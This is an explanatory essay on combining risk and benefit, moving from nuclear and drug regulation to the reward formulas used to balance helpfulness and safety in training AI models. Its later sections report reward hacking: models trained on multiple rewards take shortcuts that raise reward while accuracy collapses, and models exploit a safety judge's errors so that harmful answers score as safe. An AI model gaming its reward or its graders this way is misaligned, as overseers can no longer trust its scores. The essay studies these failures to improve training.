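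Ignoring outcomes with a probability below a threshold *t* causes two problems. First, people can avoid counting a risk by dividing it into smaller ones. Suppose *t* is one in a million and the chance of a fatal accident on a trip is 1.8 in a million. The accident counts if the driver treats it as one outcome. If the driver instead lists an accident in the first half of the trip and one in the second half, each with a chance of 0.9 in a million, both are ignored. Second, the rule can exclude every outcome. In a lottery with two million tickets and one winner, each possible result has a probability of one in two million, so no results are left to average.

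Smith defines negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. Roughly, an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short, familiar drive would need one, such as failed brakes or a driver who fell asleep, but a lottery win for ticket 1,204,377 would not, since some ticket had to win. The crash can therefore be negligible while the win is not, even if the win is less probable. Smith uses this measure, which he calls *normic risk*, to decide which outcomes to ignore, and then uses probabilities for the others.

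Abnormality combines like the possibility measures in fuzzy logic. "A crash in the first half or the second half" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of those two possibilities, so dividing an outcome into smaller cases can't make it negligible.

The main weakness is that abnormality can be a very poor guide to how often people die. Suppose a machine cures headaches but kills a bystander if a random number generator produces one particular number out of a trillion. That number is as normal as any other, so the risk isn't negligible, and anyone who gives life lexical priority must refuse to use the machine. They may still drive to the pharmacy, which is far more dangerous. It is also hard to say what is abnormal for a new technology, since nobody has yet seen how it normally behaves.

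### Acceptable risks add up

The philosopher Michael Huemer objected in 2010 that a series of acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the panel releases ten systems to vetted users, each with an independent yearly risk of 0.004. Each risk is below the limit of 0.005, but the probability of at least one serious incident in a year is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 3.9%. That is nearly eight times the limit and almost twice the risk of the open release that the panel rejected.

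If the benefits and losses simply add up, ten releases are worth ten times as much as one, so an expected-value calculation gives the panel the same answer whether it considers them singly or together. Someone who thinks that benefits can't justify a 3.9% risk can't use this argument.

The panel could apply the limit to the total instead. To keep ten equal risks below 0.005 in total, it would have to keep each one below about 0.0005, and only withholding meets that limit. But it would then have to decide what the total includes, which could be one year's releases, everything the company has ever released, or the releases of every company in the industry. Stefánsson points out a related difficulty with the precautionary principle, which may allow each of several chemicals but forbid the whole set, even if the chemicals don't interact. A risk manager can avoid this conflict only by remembering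 every past decision and foreseeing every future one.

He also notes that many other rules give conflicting advice about single decisions and series of decisions, as when each of many actions does trivial harm but the total harm is large. This makes the problem less of an objection to limits in particular, but doesn't solve it. Normic risk doesn't solve it either. On Smith's theory, if each of ten thousand outcomes is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is the possibility that at least one of them happens, even when that is quite probable. This keeps the theory consistent, but a regulator responsible for ten thousand installations would be wrong to rely on it.

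### The regulators' three zones

Safety regulators in Britain use limits and trade-offs together. Their approach goes back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose 1986 report recommended publishing guidelines on tolerable risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published guidelines in 1988 that divide risks into three zones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now oversees nuclear safety, and its 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* gives these boundaries for a person's yearly risk of death.

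| Zone | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | Between the two | Between the two |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

Large accidents have separate levels. The upper level for accidents that kill 100 people or more is one in 100,000 per year for a whole site, and the lower level is one in 10 million. Because these figures cover the whole site, an operator can't meet them just by dividing its accidents into smaller categories. ONR also tells its inspectors to be wary of operators who repeatedly extend a "temporary" period of higher risk, and not to accept a case that relies only on averaging the risk over a longer time.

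ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that people tolerate a risk to get certain benefits, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible. "Tolerable" therefore does not mean "acceptable" here. Even at the upper boundary of what is tolerable, the risk is substantial. A worker who faced a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for 40 years would have about a 3.9% chance of dying from it.

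British law requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" in all three zones. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR has no fixed formula for gross disproportion, but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. Suppose a filter costs £1.5 million and prevents harm that analysts value at £200,000. The filter would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. At a factor of ten, though, the operator would have to fit it, because the limit on spending would be £2 million.

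The middle zone therefore puts a price on harm but gives safety extra weight. Apart from legal limits on radiation doses, the boundaries are ONR policy, not law. Although risks above the upper boundary are called "unacceptable", a plant may continue to operate there if the operator shows that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further in the short term. ONR then expects a plan to reduce it as soon as possible. Some exceptions are unavoidable, because shutting down a hazardous waste store doesn't remove the waste.

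In the lowest zone, inspectors check that the estimate is sound and generally don't ask for more. The 2026 draft calls the lower boundary a "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target. The boundary is meant to save the regulator's time, so it doesn't imply that a one-in-a-million chance of death is morally unimportant.

The limits that people most often propose for deadly risks, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, are hard to check by counting deaths. Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that studies of disease can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is about 10% or more of the existing risk. A person's lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as lung cancer or heart disease is around 10%, so an extra lifetime risk of 1 in 100 could go unnoticed. Regulators therefore have to rely on calculations from the failure rates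 of individual parts, or add a large safety factor.

The figures are also open to political argument. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a British government taskforce, argued that the government, not individual regulators, should set the national standard for tolerable risk. The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* reports that the taskforce also wanted to replace the "grossly disproportionate" test with one of proportionality. The filter might fail the new test. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government is acting on all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

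### Formulas that penalise extremes

Medicine regulators face a similar choice, since a drug's benefits may or may not make up for its side effects. The most common formula adds weighted scores, so a drug that helps almost nobody can win by being very safe. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared it with three alternatives that penalise extreme values without setting a sharp limit. Let *b* be the probability that a patient benefits and *s* the probability that the patient avoids a side effect. If both matter equally, the formulas are

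| Rule | Score | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5*b* + 0.5*s* | Higher |
| Multi-linear | 0.4*b* + 0.4*s* + 0.2*bs* | Higher |
| Product | *b*^0.5 × *s*^0.5 | Higher |
| Scale Loss Score | 1/*b*^0.5 + 1/*s*^0.5 | Lower |

If *b* or *s* is zero, the product is zero and the Scale Loss Score is infinite, so nothing can make up for a complete failure on either one. The linear and multi-linear rules do not have this safeguard.

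Menzies and colleagues simulated trials of two drugs with 100 patients each. They compared each of nine combinations of benefit and risk for the first drug with 81 combinations for the second, making 729 scenarios, and ran each scenario 2,500 times. A rule recommended a drug if, based on the data, it had more than an 80% probability of having the better score. The table shows how often each rule recommended the first drug in four of the scenarios.

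| First drug: benefit, side effect | Second drug: benefit, side effect | Linear | Multi-linear | Product | Scale Loss Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 20%, 10% | 2% | 8% | 70% | 90% |
| 50%, 50% | 70%, 70% | 20% | 25% | 49% | 61% |
| 10%, 10% | 60%, 70% | 68% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 90%, 90% | 80%, 90% | 75% | 68% | 27% | 23% |

In the third row, the linear rule usually recommends a drug that helps only one patient in ten. It can also favour very harmful drugs. When the first drug helped 50% of patients and harmed 50%, and the second helped 90% but harmed 70%, the linear rule recommended the second in 92% of trials, while the Scale Loss Score recommended it in 13%.

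The product rule and the Scale Loss Score make a different mistake when both drugs are very harmful. In the last row, the first drug is clearly better because it helps more patients without harming more. But the penalty for harm is so large that the difference in benefit barely affects the scores. The product rule recommended the worse drug in 13% of trials and the Scale Loss Score in 17%, compared with 1% for each of the other two rules. Menzies and colleagues answer that nobody should recommend either drug anyway.

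The choice of rule also changed the result with real data on the antidepressant fluoxetine. With 58% of the weight on whether patients responded, the probability that fluoxetine was better than a placebo was about 67% under the linear rule and 66% under the multi-linear rule, but it passed the 80% mark under the product (80.4%) and the Scale Loss Score (81.4%).

Menzies and colleagues recommend the product or the Scale Loss Score. Their simulations show how the rules differ but not which rule is right, because the simulations included no independent measure of what would be best for patients. The researchers judged the rules by two principles: nobody wants a drug with almost no benefit or extreme risk, and people accept more extra risk for a given gain when the benefit is small. Saint-Hilary and others had designed the Scale Loss Score to satisfy both.

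Expected utility suggests a different reading of the results, in which the linear rule ranks drugs correctly if a patient thinks a response is exactly as good as a side effect is bad, and the two add up. In the third row, the first drug's benefits and harms cancel out, while the second does slightly more harm than good. If this ranking seems wrong because the side effect is only mild nausea, the problem is the equal weights, not the addition. If benefits and side effects are independent, the product *b* × *s* is the share of patients who improve without a side effect (9% for the first drug and 18% for the second), so it is the right rule for a patient who cares only about that result.

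The study also tested what happens when benefits and side effects tend to occur in the same patients. With a strong positive correlation, the chance of recommending the first drug changed by at least 5 percentage points in 13.9% of scenarios under the linear rule, 6.0% under the product and 3.4% under the Scale Loss Score. This stability is useful, but none of the four scores accounts for whether the same patients get both the benefit and the harm, which some patients would care about.

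None of these formulas replaces a limit on rare disasters. A drug that kills one patient in 1,000 has an *s* of 0.999 for that harm, so the penalty is tiny unless its weight is enormous.

### Who bears the risk

All these formulas add up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh the total harm to health. The people who live nearby bear all of that harm and get only a small share of the benefits, but this makes no difference to a standard risk–benefit analysis.

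Hansson gives the example of a chemical plant with a serious gas leak. If the only qualified repairman goes in, he will stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the plant instead releases the gas, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so minimising expected deaths means sending him in. Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

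Limiting each person's risk of death to 1% would protect the repairman, but the plant would then have to release the gas, and about nine more people could be expected to die. Britain's boundaries wouldn't determine which option to choose even if they applied to such emergencies, because the repairman's risk is far above 1 in 1,000 and the neighbours' risk is above 1 in 10,000.

Limits are also hard to justify from rights alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm must be for imposing it not to violate someone's rights. He noted that a tradition forbidding the theft of even a penny has no threshold for small harms, so it gives no obvious reason to have one for small probabilities. Hansson agrees that any such limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights. But a right never to face any risk from others would be unworkable, since it would forbid driving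 through a town.

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when that right can be overridden. Requiring only that benefits outweigh risks would let one person's gain justify another's danger. Requiring each risk to bring a net benefit to every person exposed to it would rule out most traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risks and benefits. A pedestrian may be better off in a society where everyone can drive, and someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another.

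Even that isn't enough, because a society could give its dangerous jobs to one class of people and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside that society. His final proposal allows people to expose someone to a risk only if the risk is part of a wider system of risk-taking that leaves that person better off and gives them a fair share of the benefits.

Hansson calls this rule preliminary, and it gives no number or test for what counts as fair. But it would require the release panel to explain to the people who could be harmed why they should bear the risk, which neither a price nor a limit would do. A release to vetted users mainly benefits those users, while an incident could hurt people who have never heard of the system. A benefit of 0.6 and a risk of 0.004 don't show that these are different groups.

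## How are safety and helpfulness combined in training AI models?

The release panel combines its scores once, when it decides what to do with a finished system. A developer training an AI model has to choose a formula for combining similar scores much earlier, and a program then applies it to every practice answer the model writes.

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then often improve it by *reinforcement learning*. The model answers practice questions, a grader gives each answer a number called the *reward*, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The grader may be another AI model trained on human preferences, or a program that checks something definite, such as whether code passes its tests. Training needs one number for each answer because each adjustment makes an answer either more or less likely. If one answer is more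 helpful and another is safer, separate scores for helpfulness and safety don't determine which answer the program should favour.

Many recent studies use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those below average less likely. Adding 5 to every reward or doubling them all doesn't change the result, so the combined reward needs only an interval scale. But training is meant to raise the average reward over answers that the model produces partly at random, so the reward functions much like a utility, even if the developer meant it only as a grade.

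### Sums and switches

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars, and the model writes four answers. Each answer has two invented grades from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*).

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Equal-weight sum | Switch at 0.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Overview with some usable detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
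| Broad overview with advice for owners | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

reward = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*s*

With equal weights, the broad overview gets the highest reward, but the instructions score higher than the refusal. If the weight on helpfulness rises above about 0.69, the instructions score highest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that helpfulness can outweigh safety in this way, and suggests giving safety twice the weight because a harmful answer is much worse than a mediocre one. The refusal then scores 0.68 and the instructions 0.40.

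Developers mostly find the weights by experiment. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to use tools safely, uses different weights for different types of task, chosen by testing which work best. Very unequal weights can make training unstable and lower the final scores. This happened in *SAVeR²* (2026), which adds several safety rewards together, when one reward had four times the weight of the others.

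Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used a switch instead. In its simplest form, the reward is

*s* if *s* is below a threshold, and *h* otherwise

This stops a very helpful answer from making up for a very low safety score. However, safety has no effect on the reward above the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.2 the borderline overview gets the highest reward. The rule also ranks the instructions above the refusal, because it compares the instructions' safety score (0.10) with the refusal's helpfulness score (0.05). Developers can avoid this by using the safety score for every answer to a risky question.

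Training can also withhold reward from unsafe answers. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) sets the main part of the reward to 0 if following the advice would seriously harm the business, and otherwise to the share of ten quality criteria that the advice meets. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to safe answers and 0 to unsafe ones, but refusing a harmless request also earns 0.

The condition about refusals matters because a model can easily be safe by never helping. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that depends only on whether the AI safety classifier Qwen3Guard rates an answer "safe". It warns that training on safety alone can make a model degenerate, and proposes a second reward that also counts helpfulness and a low refusal rate.

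### A limit on average harm

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the goal of Safe RLHF as maximizing the model's average helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score at or below a limit *τ*. A further term in the training objective keeps the model close to its starting version.

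The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. Each answer gets

reward = helpfulness − *λ* × cost

where *λ* is called a Lagrange multiplier. The program raises *λ* when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. If the cost of an answer in the table is 1 − *s*, the broad overview beats the instructions once *λ* is above about 0.44. At any given moment this is just a weighted sum, and a *λ* of 0.44 corresponds to a weight on helpfulness of 0.69. The difference is that the program finds the weight during training.

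Like other limits, this one implies a weight on harm relative to helpfulness, but here the program calculates that weight, *λ*, explicitly. *λ* depends on how much helpfulness the model must give up to meet the limit, not on how bad the harm is. If the model learns to give safe answers that are just as helpful, *λ* can fall close to zero even though the harm is still as serious.

The limit also applies to the average cost across answers. With a limit of 0.1, one answer in nine could give step-by-step instructions at a cost of 0.9 if the other eight had a cost of zero. Later methods address this in different ways. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD places a condition on the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves a similar problem with ordinary supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the model unchanged and makes the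 trade-off during text generation.

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the constrained method to models that take both images and text. They found training highly unstable and added a bound to steady it. They report that safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, so a limit on harm doesn't have to make a model less useful.

A fixed penalty can also work when a program can check for violations. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained AI agents on tasks with restricted permissions, giving the full task reward for compliant work and subtracting a penalty for violations. These agents completed the task safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% before training and 25.0% after training on the task reward alone.

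### OpenAI's product

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to either answer fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This worked poorly for "dual-use" questions, which could come from a hobbyist or a criminal. For example, OpenAI's o3 model refused to explain how to set off a firework compound at a distance when the request sounded malicious, but gave the same information when it sounded technical.

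The newer method grades the answer instead of the request and multiplies two grades from 0 to 1:

reward = *h* × *s*

A fully compliant answer has an *s* of 1, a severe or definite violation has an *s* of 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. An answer gets a high *h* if it does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. A definite violation therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is. A helpful refusal can get a much higher reward than a flat one.

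Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Each model answered each prompt four times. The models in the controlled pair differed only in safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, training data and general ability.

In the controlled pair, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on other prompts about the same, though safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

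The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policies then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| Pair and safety training | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
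|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusals | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled, new method | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3, refusals | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, new method | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Although training multiplied the two grades, the automatic evaluation averages helpfulness over safe answers only. This avoids giving credit for helpful but dangerous answers, but the average can mislead when models differ in safety. Suppose a model answers five prompts fully, for 4 points each, and refuses five others, for 1 point each. Its average helpfulness is 2.5. If it then answers three of the refused prompts unsafely, those answers are excluded and the average rises to about 3.1, even though the model has become more dangerous and its safe answers are no better.

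This probably doesn't explain OpenAI's results, because safety mostly held steady or improved, and the human reviewers included unsafe answers when judging helpfulness. They also preferred the new models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

The study is much weaker evidence for multiplication itself, because the new method differed from refusal training in other ways too. It taught the models three ways to respond (a direct answer, a safe partial answer, or a refusal with alternatives) before reinforcement learning began, and it gave credit for indirect help. A fair test of the formula would train two models on the same grades, multiplying them for one model and using a weighted sum for the other.

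### What does a safety grade of 0.5 mean?

Under OpenAI's definition, a grade of 0.5 marks a borderline or minor violation. It is closest to a membership grade in the class of compliant answers. It doesn't mean that the answer is half as safe as a compliant one, which would require a unit of safety, or that it has a 50% chance of causing harm. An answer can get 0 because its violation is severe or because it is definite, so the grade doesn't separate the two.

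Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by the safety grade, an answer graded 0.5 for safety has to be twice as helpful as a fully compliant one to earn the same reward. This multiplication requires the safety grades to form a ratio scale, and nothing in their definition shows that they do. In the car theft example, the borderline overview earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, less than the broad overview's 0.60. If the grader gave the same minor violation 0.8 instead of 0.5, the borderline overview would earn 0.64 and rank first.

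If *s* were the probability that an answer does no harm, the product would have a clear meaning. It would be the answer's expected value if, as with the soft "and" in the release decision, harm only cancelled the benefit. If harm counts as a loss of *L*, the expected value becomes

*sh* − (1 − *s*)*L*

The product gives the step-by-step instructions a higher reward (0.10) than the flat refusal (0.05). If *s* were a probability, any *L* above about 0.06 would reverse that order. In practice, OpenAI would presumably give clear instructions for theft an *s* of 0, so the problem concerns answers that the grader scores as bad but not as definite violations.

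Some graders do report probabilities. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested Jev, a commercial AI judge that estimates the probability *p* that an answer helps cause harm. For harmful requests, they used 1 − *p* as the reward. For other requests, one version of their method rewarded helpfulness and subtracted the probability of a refusal, so no answer was scored on both helpfulness and harm. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, this version cut the success rate of harmful requests in a standard test from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

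Jev's probabilities were accurate on average. On one set of answers, predicted and actual rates typically differed by 1.4 percentage points, so a grade of 0.5 from Jev can be read as a probability of about one half. But Jev rated 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe with at least 93% confidence, and it never rated a safe answer as harmful with that much confidence.

A model can learn to exploit such errors during training, because it gets a high reward for any harmful answer that the judge rates as safe. The rate of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs with 1 − *p* as the reward, though the fall was statistically clear in only seven. When Lee and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to every answer with *p* below 0.5 and 0 to the rest, that rate rose in both runs. Rounding the probability gives a 49% risk and a 1% risk the same reward, so the model gains nothing by reducing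 a risk that is already below 50%.

Graders with named levels raise a similar question about how to count the middle level. Qwen3Guard labels answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Its developers counted "controversial" as not safe when they used it as a reward, while Lee and colleagues counted it as safe when they used the same classifier to measure harm. Both choices suit their purposes, but the label itself doesn't determine which to use. The *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) instead learns from examples of varying severity to produce a graded score that separates borderline violations from severe ones. This score is more useful for training than a yes-or-no label, but it measures severity and can't be read as a probability.

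### Heavier penalties for low scores

Another approach transforms the scores before adding them. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses of ordinary sums. Several mildly good scores can offset one terrible score, and raising an already good score counts as much as raising an unacceptable one by the same amount.

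They borrowed the curved utility functions that economists use for consumption. Let *r* be a score and *τ* the lowest satisfactory level. In the version that worked best, the new score is

ln(*r* − *τ* + 1) if *r* is above *τ*, and *β*(*r* − *τ*) otherwise

The logarithm makes further gains count less once the score is satisfactory, and a *β* above 1 makes shortfalls count more. The researchers used *β* = 2 and *τ* = 0, and changed only the harmlessness score.

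Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both pairs of scores add up to 2. After the change, the first answer totals 5 − 6 = −1 and the second totals 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, so training favours the second.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using a larger Gemma model as the judge. Excluding ties, the new model beat one trained on the ordinary sum in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Most of the improvement came from the heavier penalty. Without it, the model became evasive and much less helpful.

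These results concern safety scores directly, but they come from one small model and one automatic judge. The researchers tried several values of *β* and *τ* and kept those that won the most comparisons. They did not derive the new scores from standard gambles, so the scores are not utilities, even though they have the shape of a utility function.

*FACES* (2026) compared rules for combining scores on 1,829 existing replies in emotional-support conversations, each scored on five dimensions. When replies were ranked by a weighted sum, 11 of those in the top quarter (2.4%) met the study's criterion for a critical failure. None did under the geometric mean, the minimum or a rule with a gate. The comparison only ranked finished replies, and a rule that ranks them well may still cause problems when a model trains on it for thousands of steps.

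### Rising rewards, wrong answers

A model can often raise its total reward most easily by improving on the wrong aim. Two papers from 2026 study this problem with rewards other than safety scores. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the problem must occur.

In the model, each answer earns 0 or 1 point for a main aim, such as being correct, and 0 or 1 point for a side aim, such as being short. The AI can take a shortcut, work carefully or do something that earns nothing. The shortcut always earns the side point, and it also earns the main point with probability *η*. Careful work earns both points with probability *η*. When it doesn't earn both, it earns only the main point with probability *ρ* and otherwise earns nothing.

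The theorem applies to any *symmetric* rule, one that gives the same result if the two marks are swapped. The rule must give more for one mark than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. If *η* and *ρ* are both below 1, the probability of taking the shortcut approaches 1 under GRPO with random variation averaged out, even if the AI starts out working carefully most of the time.

The reason is that a symmetric rule pays the same for either mark alone, and the side mark is easier to get. If *f* is the reward for a pair of marks, the shortcut's average lead is

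(1 − *η*)(1 − *ρ*)(*f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0))

Let *η* be 0.1 and *ρ* be 0.9, and let the reward be the average of the two marks. The shortcut is correct 10% of the time and earns 0.55 on average, while careful work is correct 91% of the time and earns 0.505. Training therefore favors the shortcut, which lowers accuracy by 81 percentage points and raises the average reward by 0.045.

Li and colleagues then trained real models on mathematics problems. One side reward favored answers shorter than 200 tokens (pieces of words). A second, deliberately flawed side reward favored any answer that was a negative number, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four tries.

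| Reward rule | Short answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Short answers, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answers, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal-weight sum | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
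| Gated reward | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

With the equal-weight sum, the models trained to be brief wrote bare guesses about nine tokens long. In programming, a side reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, similarly cut the smaller model's success rate from 32.5% to zero and the larger model's from 59.3% to 10.8%. Tests with Llama models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model also produced collapses or unstable shortcuts.

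Giving correctness nine times the weight of the secondary reward helped in only one of the four mathematics cases, partly because of how GRPO rescales rewards. Suppose none of eight answers is correct, but two earn the secondary reward. Those two get 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the weight, and the other six get 0. GRPO then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the two answers about 1.73 either way. Reducing the secondary reward's weight therefore makes no difference on the hardest problems, where no answer is correct.

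The theorem doesn't cover the minimum or OpenAI's product, because neither rewards an answer that earns only one mark. Yet the minimum also failed badly in three of the four cases. When every mark is 0 or 1, the minimum and the product are equal, so these failures are a reason to be cautious about the product too. But OpenAI's grades can take values in between, and a good refusal earns partial credit for helpfulness, which may give a model a better option than guessing.

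Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar collapse when mathematics answers earned three equally weighted rewards, one each for being correct, properly formatted and suitably short. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three tests fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterward.

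The damage depended on the model and the training method. Under the same fixed weights, DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. With PPO, another reinforcement learning method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct ended at 54.3%. Fixed weights don't always damage a model, but a developer can't tell from the total reward whether they have, and so has to track each score separately.

### Gates and adaptive weights

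The gated reward in the table is Li and colleagues' own remedy, *Trust-Anchored Gating*. It makes one aim the anchor and pays for the other only when an answer meets the anchor. With *a* as the anchor's mark and *b* as the other,

reward = *a*(1 + *λb*)/(1 + *λ*)

The positive number *λ* sets the bonus for the second mark. With *λ* = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer scores 0.5 and a correct short one scores 1. In the mathematics tests, this shortened answers by 33% and 44% while keeping accuracy close to that of models trained only on correctness.

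To choose the anchor, the method briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and picks the reward that changes the model least. The idea is that exploiting a loophole usually requires behaviour the original model almost never showed. The method picked correctness every time, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

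It is unclear how well this would carry over to safety. With safety as the anchor and *λ* = 1, the formula would give the flat refusal about car theft 0.525 and the borderline overview 0.45. The product ranks them in the opposite order, at 0.05 and 0.40. A developer might well prefer the formula's order, but it gives more than half of the full reward to an answer that tells the user nothing. With helpfulness as the anchor, the instructions would earn 0.55 and the refusal only 0.05, so someone still has to decide which aim comes first.

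Yuan, Fan and colleagues proposed changing the weight of each score during training, giving more weight to scores that are low, unstable or not improving, and less to scores that are already high. This method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 37.5% under fixed weights. The gains were small when the scores were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

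The paper leaves safety training to future work, and its method might need changes for it. If 99% of a model's answers were safe, the safety score would be high and steady, so the method would give it less weight. Reducing the weight this way makes sense for formatting, but with safety, the remaining 1% could include the answers that matter most.

The same problem has occurred in practice. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends giving the other rewards only when an answer is correct. This is one author's experience, again without safety scores, but the recommendation matches the remedy suggested by Li and colleagues' experiments.

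### One grader for both aims

Developers can avoid choosing a formula by training a single grader on examples of both helpful and harmless answers, so that it has to learn the trade-off from people's choices. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested how well this works by training 54 graders, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both, using six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. The study concerns safety scores directly, but it doesn't train a model on the graders' rewards.

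The mixed graders often did worse than the specialists. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed graders got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These shares were as high as 96% and 87% on simple tests, such as ordinary instructions and refusing offensive requests, but fell to about 24% on tests with deliberately misleading answers.

Part of the gap comes from how the study measured it. The harmlessness specialists were right 99% of the time on a test where the model should refuse, but only 6% on a matching test where it should answer. They seem to have rated refusals higher almost regardless of the question, while the helpfulness specialists tended to rate answers higher. At least one of two such graders will be right about most questions, so a mixed grader can match them both only by distinguishing questions the model should refuse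 from those it should answer.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that nearly half of the units most active for helpfulness inside the graders were among the most active for harmlessness. Copying the activity of these shared units from a helpfulness specialist into a mixed grader shifted its judgements in the opposite direction from copying it from a harmlessness specialist. Larger graders might separate the two aims better. With separate graders, a developer can at least see which score is low before a formula combines them.

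## How are risk and benefit combined in deciding whether to release an AI model?

A developer with a finished model faces the same choice as the invented release panel: release it openly, release it to vetted users, or withhold it. The panel had a yearly probability of a serious incident for each option, but real developers rarely publish such figures. They mostly test what the model can do and infer from the results how dangerous it would be to release.

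### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

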